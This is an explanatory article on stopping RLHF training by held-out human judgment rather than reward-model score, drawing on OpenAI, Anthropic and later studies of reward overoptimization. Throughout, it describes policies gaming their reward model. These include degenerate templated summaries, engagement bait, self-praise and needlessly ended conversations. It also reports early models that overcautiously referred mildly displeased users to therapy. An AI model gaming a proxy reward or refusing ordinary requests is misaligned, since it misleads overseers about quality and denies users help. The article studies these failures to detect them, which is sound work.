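# Stopping RLHF Training by Held-Out Human Evaluation Instead of Reward-Model Score

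## What an RLHF run optimizes and what it means to stop it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers is better. They collect many such judgments, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then train the language model to raise the reward model's score. This score is an imperfect proxy for human preference. In published experiments, it keeps rising after human judges have stopped preferring the outputs, so a developer who waits for it to level off can end up with a worse model than one who stopped earlier. Deciding when to stop therefore requires a measurement from outside the training loop. The most direct one is held-out human evaluation, in which people compare the model's answers on prompts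 kept out of training and developers don't use these judgments to train any model.

### From human comparisons to a trained policy

An early OpenAI project shows the stages simply. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" started with a model trained to continue internet text and fine-tuned it, with supervised learning, on summaries people had written of their own posts. The filtered dataset held 123,169 posts with such summaries. The fine-tuned model already writes passable summaries, and it is the starting model from which all later drift is measured.

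Next, hired labelers compared pairs of summaries. For each pair, they read the post and chose the better summary. The summaries came from sources including the starting model, later versions of the model and the original human authors. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

The reward model starts life as a copy of the starting model with one change: a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next token. The team trained it to minimize

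loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

averaged over all comparisons. Here x is the post, y₁ the summary that the labeler chose, y₂ the one the labeler rejected, and r the reward model's score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives this loss from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. In that model each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e^r turns that share into σ of the score gap.

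A gap of 0 thus predicts an even split between the two answers, a gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the labeler chose the higher-scored answer and 2.13 if the labeler chose the other one. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

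Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy, the language model being trained, begins as a copy of the starting model. It writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the finished summary, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights in limited steps. This makes summaries that scored better than expected more probable and those that scored worse less probable. In the OpenAI project, this loop ran for 1 million summaries. The loop runs without human involvement, which makes the method attractive but also means that errors in the reward model can go unnoticed.

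Developers now combine this stage with others. Lambert describes some recipes that add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and others that merge several specialist models into one. But when a learned reward model supplies the score, the loop still works this way.

### The penalty for drifting

The policy does not train on the raw score alone. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

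R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y for prompt x, π_start(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to the same answer, and β is a number that the developer chooses. They set β to 0.05 in their main runs. Suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the summary loses 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points of reward. The gain in score has to exceed 0.15 before the shift pays.

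The authors give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. Lambert notes that most RLHF implementations still included such a penalty in 2026.

Averaged over the answers that the policy writes, the logarithm in the formula is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model:

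KL = Σ π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

with the sum running over all possible answers. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. For a small example, take a prompt with only two possible answers, and let the starting model write each of them half the time. If the policy now writes the first answer 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. At 99% it is 0.64 nats, and a policy that always wrote the first answer would stand at 0.69. With no change the divergence is 0. Developers often speak of it as a distance, although it is not symmetrical: swapping the two models in the 90% case gives 0.51 rather than 0.37.

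Developers can't sum over every possible text, so they estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to them. The difference for each answer is the sum of the differences for its tokens, so an average of 0.1 nats per token, hardly noticeable in any one word, comes to 4.8 nats over a 48-token summary.

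With the penalty in place the run does have an endpoint. A run has converged when further training no longer raises its objective, and Lambert derives the policy that maximizes this one:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

According to the formula, that endpoint can be extreme. With β at 0.05, scoring 1 point higher than another summary multiplies a summary's odds against it by e^20, roughly 485 million. The reward model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring summary only 73% of the time, but the converged policy would almost always write it, even if the 1-point advantage were a mistake. A larger β brings the endpoint closer to the starting model, but the developer can't determine from the formula which β yields the answers that people like best.

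### Checkpoints, win rates and Elo scores

During a run, developers periodically save copies of the policy, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint can generate answers for people to judge.

Researchers usually report those judgments as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. A win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent. Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written summaries as a fixed opponent. Judges preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

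A common scale helps when there are many checkpoints and few direct comparisons between them. The Anthropic study *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses the Elo system from chess. If Δ is one model's Elo score minus its opponent's, the expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). The reward-model loss uses the same logistic curve on a different scale, so a difference of 1 point in reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

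| Gap in reward-model score | Gap in Elo score | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87 | 62% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 348 | 88% |
| 3 | 521 | 95% |

The conversion lets people test the reward-model score. If a late checkpoint scores on average 1 point above an early one, the gap in effect predicts that judges will prefer the late one roughly 73% of the time. If judges split evenly, the prediction is wrong at that point in the run. Bai and colleagues checked such predictions on comparisons held out from reward-model training. The predictions were very accurate for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly underconfident for one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The team trusted the scores only within the range that the check covered, because they had seen significant failures once RLHF pushed scores much higher.

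Developers can also raise the reward-model score without training by using best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Raising n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model rewards, much as further training does. Lambert notes that best-of-n sampling keeps the outputs much closer to the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence, than PPO does. That makes it a useful comparison when researchers study how far a reward model can be trusted.

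### Ending a run, keeping a checkpoint, releasing a model

People who say that a team "stopped" an RLHF run may have any of three decisions in mind.

Ending the run means switching off the computation. The question there is whether more training is likely to produce a better checkpoint than any saved so far, and whether the chance is worth the cost. A team that has saved checkpoints often enough loses only time and money by running too long, because it can go back. Ending too early costs little more if the team can pick the run up again from its last save. Lambert recounts how the developers of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, did this. Their final reinforcement-learning runs took about 5 days. After releasing the model they continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 processors and published the result as Olmo 3.1. (This was the kind of training that rewards checkable answers,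 with no reward model of human preferences, but the decision to end a run has the same structure.)

To choose which checkpoint to keep, a developer ranks models that already exist, without favoring the last one by default. The ranking depends on what the developer wants to measure. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team preferred a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning to others that did best on chat benchmarks judged by a language model.

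To decide whether to release a model, developers compare one checkpoint with a standard that doesn't depend on the run, such as the model users already have or a safety requirement. The best checkpoint of a poor run can fail to meet that standard. So can a checkpoint with a high win rate, since judges who compare two answers for helpfulness are not testing whether the model will assist with a crime.

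A stopping criterion is the measurement used to decide when to end a run or which checkpoint to keep. Held-out human comparisons are best suited to choosing a checkpoint, because they rank models directly. They also help decide when to end a run, but only in hindsight, because judges can tell that quality has fallen since the previous checkpoint but cannot predict a decline.

### What "held-out" requires

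Developers use human judgments in RLHF to train the reward model, to choose a checkpoint, and to support the quality figure they report. They need separate data for each of these uses.

The comparisons used to train the reward model cannot be used to choose a checkpoint, because labelers compared texts written before the run, not the ones the policy writes now. Those comparisons bear on the new texts only through the reward model's score, and the reliability of that score is in doubt. People therefore have to judge new answers, and they should judge answers to new prompts, since a policy may do better on prompts it has trained on than on those users will send.

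The judgments used to choose a checkpoint tend to overstate its quality, because picking the highest of several noisy results favours a lucky one. Suppose ten checkpoints would each win exactly 60% of an unlimited number of comparisons. If a developer tests each on a separate set of 200 comparisons, the results will scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of the ten will on average show about 65%. The choice is still sound, since all ten are equally good, but the extra 5 points are due to chance and would on average disappear in a fresh set of judgments.

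Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside 1,913 validation posts for model selection during development and leaving them out of their published evaluations. Selection can still leak in less obvious ways. The same team trained its reward models with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept whichever performed best on the development part of the validation data. The judgments in that data weren't used to train the weights, but they helped determine which reward model the policy trained against, so they are not fully independent of it.

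Anthropic separated evaluation data from training data less strictly. Bai and colleagues deployed several RLHF models at once to track progress through crowdworkers' choices between them, and they also added these comparisons to their training data. This is a sensible use of expensive labels, since a reward model improves when it learns from the outputs of recent policies. But once a reward model has trained on a comparison, that comparison is no longer an independent check on the policies trained against that reward model, so under a strict definition it is not held out.

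### Overfitting and overoptimization

Early stopping is an old technique in supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce known correct answers. The developer trains on one part of the data and periodically computes the same loss on a part held back. Both losses fall at first. When the held-back loss begins to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting, or memorizing its examples, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from just before the rise. One metric is enough to detect overfitting because the held-back loss measures performance on the same task with new data.

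Applying the same routine to RLHF would mean holding back some prompts and computing the reward-model score on them. This would expose a policy that had merely memorized good answers to its training prompts, but it would miss a more characteristic failure. Suppose the reward model gives high scores to long, confident-sounding answers whether or not they help. A policy that has learned to write such answers will write them for new prompts too, so its score will rise on both training and held-back prompts. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, in which performance fails to carry over to new examples of the same task, from overoptimization, in which the policy truly improves at the measured objective while that objective diverges from what people want. New prompts alone cannot reveal overoptimization, so the developer needs a measure other than the reward-model score, which is the argument for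 using human judges.

The two failures are connected, though, because the policy can learn any error the reward model picks up in training. A reward model is itself a supervised model and can overfit its comparisons, which is why, according to Lambert, developers commonly train it for a single pass over the data. It may also be unable to represent what people prefer, however many comparisons it is trained on, and labelers' choices in a controlled setting may differ from what eventual users want. Lambert considers it an open question which errors in the process cause which visible symptoms, such as flattery or needless hedging.

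A program can calculate a held-out loss every few minutes with very little compute, whereas each human judgment requires a person to read two answers. Developers can therefore track the reward-model score and the KL divergence continuously, but can have people evaluate only a limited number of checkpoints.

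## Why the reward-model score keeps rising after quality has peaked

OpenAI's summarization project provides the most direct evidence that people can stop preferring a policy's outputs while its reward-model score is still rising. Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could optimize against one reward model before its scores became useless. They used PPO to train several policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the KL penalty β so that some policies could move further from the starting model and reach higher scores. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

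Since gaps in reward-model score convert into win rates, the team could compare predicted and actual win rates. Under light optimization, labelers judged that the summaries improved. As optimization grew stronger, the actual win rate fell further below the predicted one. Eventually, policies with higher scores wrote summaries that people liked less.

In the project's records, three policies trained against this reward model had KL divergences from the starting model of 3.8 nats at a KL penalty of β = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving the penalty multiplied the divergence by five. The team also printed summaries from a policy with a divergence of 250 nats, which is more than 5 nats per token for summaries of at most 48 tokens. That policy was typically about 180 times as likely as the starting model to write each token it wrote.

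Stiennon and colleagues call the policy's summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still convey the rough gist of each post. One Reddit user gave his age, sex and city and said he would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continues with complaints about his fitness progress, and ends with a profane plea for help. The seven other printed samples follow much the same template, and all eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row and a plea for help with the word "pls".

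Most of these templated summaries mention a person, a problem, a reason, a consequence and a request, which a good summary of an advice post might well include. They also run long, and length is a known weakness of the project's reward models. In a separate test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the project's later 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

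The experiment covers a single task, and its policies come from runs with different penalties, so it does not trace one run through time. Bai and colleagues compared checkpoints from within a run. Crowdworkers conversed with two models at once and chose the reply they preferred at each turn. The team computed Elo scores from these choices and compared them with those the reward model implied on held-out prompts. The crowdworkers' choices showed that training clearly improved the model, but the reward model had predicted a considerably larger improvement.

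Some of that gap came from the way the team made the predictions. On the held-out prompts, a checkpoint wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the crowdworkers' conversations the models under test wrote every reply. When the team applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared.

Score differences may also not add up. If checkpoint B scores 2 points above A, and C scores 2 points above B, the reward model predicts that people will choose C over A 98% of the time, but the actual rate may differ. To test whether the size of the scores was the cause, the team recalculated the Elo scores using only the reward model's choice of winner in each comparison, and found no significant difference. The rest of the gap probably arises because the reward model ranks the trained policies' replies wrongly.

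Anthropic's result is milder than OpenAI's because quality did improve, but by less than the reward-model score indicated. A team that watched only that score could not have told the two cases apart.

### How optimization selects for errors

A reward model learns from the answers that labelers compared, which can cover a narrow range. The reward model in OpenAI's experiment had trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Fewer than 6% included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved only 1.8 nats from its starting model. The most strongly selected summaries in the data came from best-of-63 sampling, which corresponds to 3.2 nats. A policy at 19 nats was therefore writing summaries of a kind that the reward model had rarely, if ever, trained on, and the policy at 250 nats was writing in an odd style of its own.

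The loss function penalizes wrong scores only within the range of the training data. Outside that range, the score depends on whichever features went with winning answers in the training comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), likewise describes how a high score goes with real quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the policy into regions that the training data barely covers, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

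In these regions, the reward model will score some good answers too low and some bad ones too high. Optimization makes high-scoring answers more common, including the overrated ones, which raises the average score. It also makes underrated answers rarer, so the team loses possible improvements without noticing.

A small calculation shows how much of a high score may be error. Write the score as r = q + e, where q is the answer's quality and e the reward model's error. Suppose that q and e vary independently across possible answers, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. Among answers with score r, the average error is then

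r × σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

If the errors have a third of the spread of quality, as they might near the training data, a tenth of a high score is error. That share rises to half if the spreads are equal, and to 80% if the errors have twice the spread of quality. As a policy moves into regions with larger errors, the same gain in score therefore reflects less improvement in quality.

This explains why the win rate lags behind the prediction, but not why it declines, because in this simple model a higher score still goes with somewhat higher quality. For quality to fall, features that the reward model overrates have to displace features that people value. A 48-token summary has little room for both a stock complaint and the details of the post. Once the policy has made most of the real improvements that the reward model rewards, replacing substance with overrated features may be the easiest way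 left to raise the score, and PPO will push the policy to do so. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term overoptimization only for this stage, when raising the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward.

Anthropic ran into this problem during ordinary development. Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed even mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues compared the policy's scores with those in the human comparison data. The policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the data on prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies, but were still well within the usual range on ordinary requests for help.

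The team's method of collecting harmlessness data made this worse. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so the conversations contained many examples of what to avoid and few of how to respond thoughtfully to a harmful request. The model could score very well by simply refusing or by referring the user to a therapist. The team concluded that it had overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness. A run can therefore pass its peak quality on one kind of prompt before reaching it on another, and an average score over both will hide this.

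### An example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true acceptability, which stands for what people want, and a spurious score, which stands for anything else that raises the reward. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

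| Answer | Probability under the starting model | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer C is the worst of the three but has the highest reward. The reward still looks very good on the starting model's outputs, where its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. If a developer drew pairs of different answers from the starting model and asked people which was better, the answer they chose would have the higher reward 92% of the time, because the model rarely produces C.

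Once a run has converged, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). With β = 0.1, the weight of answer A is 0.49 × e^6.2, or about 241. The weights of B and C are about 60 and 12. Dividing each by their total of 313 gives probabilities of 77%, 19% and 4%. The same calculation for smaller values of β shows what happens as the penalty weakens. (Gans gives the acceptability for the starting model and for the limit, and the other figures follow from his formula.)

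| β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Weak optimization mostly moves probability from B to A. A's reward is 0.14 higher than B's, and A is the better answer. Once B has almost vanished, the mean reward can rise only if probability moves from A to C. C's reward is only 0.02 higher than A's, but the formula divides that gap by β. At β = 0.005, the odds of C against A are multiplied by e^4, or about 55, which more than makes up for C's rarity. The mean reward rises in every row of the table, while acceptability peaks at about 0.86 and then falls well below its starting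 value.

The reward's accuracy changes just as sharply. At β = 0.005, any two different answers from the policy are almost certain to be A and C, and the worse one always has the higher reward. The reward's agreement with people therefore drops from 92% to almost zero, even though no answer's reward has changed. Labelers' judgments showed the same kind of reversal in the OpenAI experiment. Gans chose the numbers to produce this reversal, so the example shows how a useful reward model can mislead but not how soon this would happen in a real run.

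### What held-out scores leave undetected

Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the error, because the reward model makes the same error when it scores the new answers. If each of a thousand held-out prompts had its own versions of answers A, B and C, the policy trained at β = 0.005 would get an average reward of about 0.634 on them, the same as in training.

Developers also test the reward model on human comparisons kept out of its training. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, a paper on the mismatch between what developers train for and what they want, Lambert and Calandra put the typical maximum accuracy on such comparisons at 60–75%. They argue that developers routinely assume, without proof, that the current policy's reward-model score tracks other evaluations of the policy. Common practice in reinforcement learning encourages this assumption, since engineers tend to take a rising reward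 as a sign that the model is improving.

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same sources as the training data, so high accuracy on them shows only that the reward model is reliable on answers like those the policy gives at the start of training. The 92% in the three-answer example is a figure of this kind. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the answers improved, even for a reward model that had trained on every type of answer in the test. It was 74% on comparisons from their early models, 70% on replies that a reward model had already selected as the best of several, and 67% on replies from RLHF policies. They interpreted the decline as a sign that good replies are harder to tell apart. This is a milder problem than a reversed ranking, but it leaves more room for error on the better replies that training moves the policy toward.

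A second reward model gives a more independent check. The Anthropic team split its comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then trained policies against one of them, the train model, and scored their outputs with the other, the test model. The two models' average scores were close at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the train model's scores were higher. Because both models learned from the same kind of data, the gap suggests errors specific to the train model, such as those caused by which comparisons happened to be in its half.

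An error that both reward models make doesn't produce a gap between their scores. In the three-answer example, if a second reward model gave answer C a spurious score of 0.3 instead of the first model's 1.0, it would score the policy trained at β = 0.005 at 0.44. That is well below the starting model's 0.55, so the developer would know something had gone wrong. But if labelers in both halves of the data had tended to favor answers with C's surface features, the second reward model might also give C a spurious 1.0. Both models would then score the policy at 0.63, and the developer would take their agreement as confirmation that the policy had improved.

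Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment was not conclusive, because the two reward models might fail in correlated ways. For example, both could easily favor longer responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, notes that people tend to prefer longer responses and that reward models can pick up this bias. Splitting the data would leave the bias in both halves. Therefore, although a gap between two reward models is good evidence of overoptimization, the lack of a gap is weak evidence against it.

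### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments, from 2020 and 2022, used models that are now small or old. More recent work shows similar failures, but most of it did not have labelers compare outputs at several levels of optimization.

The nearest thing to a human replication is *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes successive versions of a commercial chat model for social applications. The developers tested each version on live users against the one then in production. At version 12, the win rate according to a reward model trained on user traffic jumped above 70%, but real users' engagement fell. The developers blamed overfitting to the reward model during reinforcement learning, and they now treat an unusually high win rate as a warning. Engagement is a poor measure of quality, since people may spend less time with an assistant that answers well, but it was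 what these developers were trying to raise. The higher win rate was therefore misleading even by their own standard.

A reward model can also predict its target correctly and still make a policy worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a reward model to predict whether users would react to a message with a "love" emoji, then tested a baseline and two optimized policies on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each. The moderately optimized policy raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7% and the aggressively optimized one by 28%, broadly in line with the reward model's predictions. But the aggressive policy also began to end conversations unnecessarily, and the developers would still have chosen it if they had judged the policies by love reactions. New human data only help if they measure something closer to what the developers want than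 the training signal does.

*AutoRule* (2025) saved a checkpoint every two steps and measured each one's win rate against the starting model on 128 prompts. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to PPO, the win rate began to fall after step 52 in two of the baseline runs but held steady in a run that added rewards for following explicit rules. A win rate of around 60% on 128 prompts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a sustained decline is better evidence of falling quality than a drop between neighboring checkpoints, which could easily be noise.

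*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) counts specific habits in responses from versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after reinforcement learning. The share of responses that ended with bait for further engagement rose by about 18 percentage points in an ordinary chat model and 23 points in one that reasoned before answering. Self-praise rose by 11 and 22 points. These counts measure how much training amplified these habits, but not whether people liked the responses less overall.

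In simulations, researchers replace the human judges with a gold reward model, usually a larger one, which can score any number of outputs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts the best-known result, from Gao and colleagues. The score that the policy trained on kept rising as the policy moved away from the starting model, while the gold score peaked and then fell. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a rise and fall appears even in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons.

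### Larger reward models

If errors in the reward model cause the problem, a better reward model should reduce it, and larger reward models do help. Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found that doubling the size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8%, against 1.1% for doubling the training data. In Anthropic's experiments, with reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the larger ones were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually did poorly when scored by the largest one.

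In all of Anthropic's split-data experiments, the scores of the train and test reward models eventually diverged, even when the train model had 52 billion parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* reports that the simulation by Gao and colleagues similarly showed a gap between the optimized and the reference reward model at every size tested.

A larger reward model may extrapolate better, which keeps its errors small over a wider range of answers. But it still learns from a limited set of comparisons, and if labelers favor length or flattery, a larger model can learn that preference at least as well as a smaller one.

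Retraining the reward model on new data addresses its limited range more directly. For its final reward models, the OpenAI team added about 12,000 comparisons involving summaries from policies it had trained against the earlier reward model. Some of those policies had moved as far as 19 nats, farther than the final policies, which moved 14 and 18 nats. Anthropic likewise retrained its reward models roughly every week on conversations with its latest policies. Retraining extends the range in which the scores are reliable, but a policy can leave that range too if it trains long enough against the new reward model.

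No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the size of the reward model while people judged the outputs. The closest recent test, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), varied the size of the policy instead, using models that handle both images and text. It reports that larger policies exploited the reward less often. Under the better of two reward designs, a 32-billion-parameter policy still exploited it at a rate of 11.9%. With a policy of the same size under the weaker design, the reward still pointed in the wrong direction on average.

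Developers' choices suggest that they don't consider the problem solved. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, uses a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model and places RLHF at the end of training. The stated reason is that a learned reward is especially vulnerable to exploitation, and running RLHF last shortens the time the policy spends optimizing against it.

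## How far to train: quality against distance from the starting model

Stopping RLHF too early gives up real improvement. To find the best stopping point, researchers need to know how good a policy's answers are at many distances from the starting model, which would require human judges to compare a very large number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a gold reward model in place of human judges. Most later simulations reuse their design, and several reuse their formulas.

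### The gold-reward-model experiment

The experiment followed the set-up of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following written instructions. The gold reward model was InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on human comparisons. The team used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, which produced 100,000 artificial comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

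The team then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. They set the starting model's average gold score to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1, so a policy's gold score is its gain over the starting model in standard deviations.

They measured distance as d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. In PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL also grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which means that d grew roughly in proportion to training. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows directly from n:

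KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Sampling 1,000 answers corresponds to 5.9 nats, and sampling 60,000 corresponds to 10.

Averaged over many prompts, the rise and fall of the gold score R followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute a lower α to ordinary noise in the proxy's scores, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They expect the β term, which eventually pulls the gold score down, to come mostly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

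The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement-learning formula. The team chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with a new experiment up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula by trying several candidates on the data they had, though they checked that a fit to low divergences extrapolated to higher ones. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. A variant with a finite slope there, d(α − β log(1 + d)), extrapolated substantially worse.

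PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to produce the same improvement and to overoptimize. A limit in nats that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for the other. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although PPO reached a higher peak.

### What a missed peak costs

The reinforcement-learning formula also implies how much quality a developer loses by stopping training at the wrong point. The figures in this part follow algebraically from the fitted curve. Gao and colleagues did not measure them.

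The curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. This happens at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Since log d* = α/β − 1, the gold score at the peak is d*(α − α + β) = βd*. At c times the ideal distance, the score is

R(cd*) = cd*(α − β log d* − β log c) = βd* × c(1 − log c)

The policy therefore keeps a share c(1 − log c) of the largest possible gain, whatever the values of α and β. Because KL is the square of d, stopping at half the ideal KL means c = √0.5, or about 0.71.

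The same steps for best-of-n sampling put the peak at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β and a remaining share of c(2 − c). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is where the maximum lies.)

| KL relative to the ideal | Share of peak gain kept, reinforcement learning | Share kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 72% | 58% |
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
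| Ideal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | Worse than the starting model |

With reinforcement learning, stopping at half the ideal KL costs about 5% of the gain, and stopping at double costs about 8%. At e² times the ideal KL, or about 7.4 times, the whole gain is gone. Overshooting costs more than undershooting by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure should prefer the earlier checkpoint. (The formula's flaw near the starting model makes the figures for very early stopping less reliable.)

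The tolerance looks smaller when measured in training time. If d grows in proportion to the number of steps, c is also the ratio of actual to ideal steps. A run of twice the ideal length reaches four times the ideal KL and loses 39% of its gain. At 2.7 times the ideal length, it loses all of the gain.

Even so, a coarse set of checkpoints is enough if the gaps between them grow geometrically. For example, if people judge the checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 steps, and the peak lies in that range, the best of the five keeps at least 94% of the peak gain. With checkpoints at every doubling of KL instead, the best one keeps at least 98.5%. Judges may be unable to tell apart two nearly equal checkpoints, but choosing the worse one then loses little quality.

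The peak is hard to predict because d* depends exponentially on α/β, but a moderate miss loses little of the gain. If α/β is 3, the peak lies at 55 nats. If β is 10% lower, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gain there is 26% larger. A developer who underestimated β by 10% would therefore aim for almost twice the ideal KL but lose only about 7% of the gain.

### A KL penalty compared with stopping early

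Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty protects quality by running PPO with penalties of different strengths. The policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any given KL divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one but no measurable improvement in gold score.

With a strong penalty, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model leveled off and the gold score settled early. A developer could have reached the same gold score by training without the penalty and stopping at that divergence. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

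If this holds generally, checkpoints from one unpenalized run can cover the same range of quality as a series of runs with different penalties. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of risks from language models, likewise treats stopping at a KL threshold as implicit KL regularization and suggests that the choice between implicit and explicit regularization may not matter much. Developers still have to choose either the KL threshold or the penalty weight β. As *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes, they often adjust β during a run to hold KL near a target, which turns the penalty into a KL budget.

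However, Gao and colleagues based this finding on gold-score curves that overlapped in one set-up, and they warned that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting model. The team could not explain why this built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on distance from the starting model.

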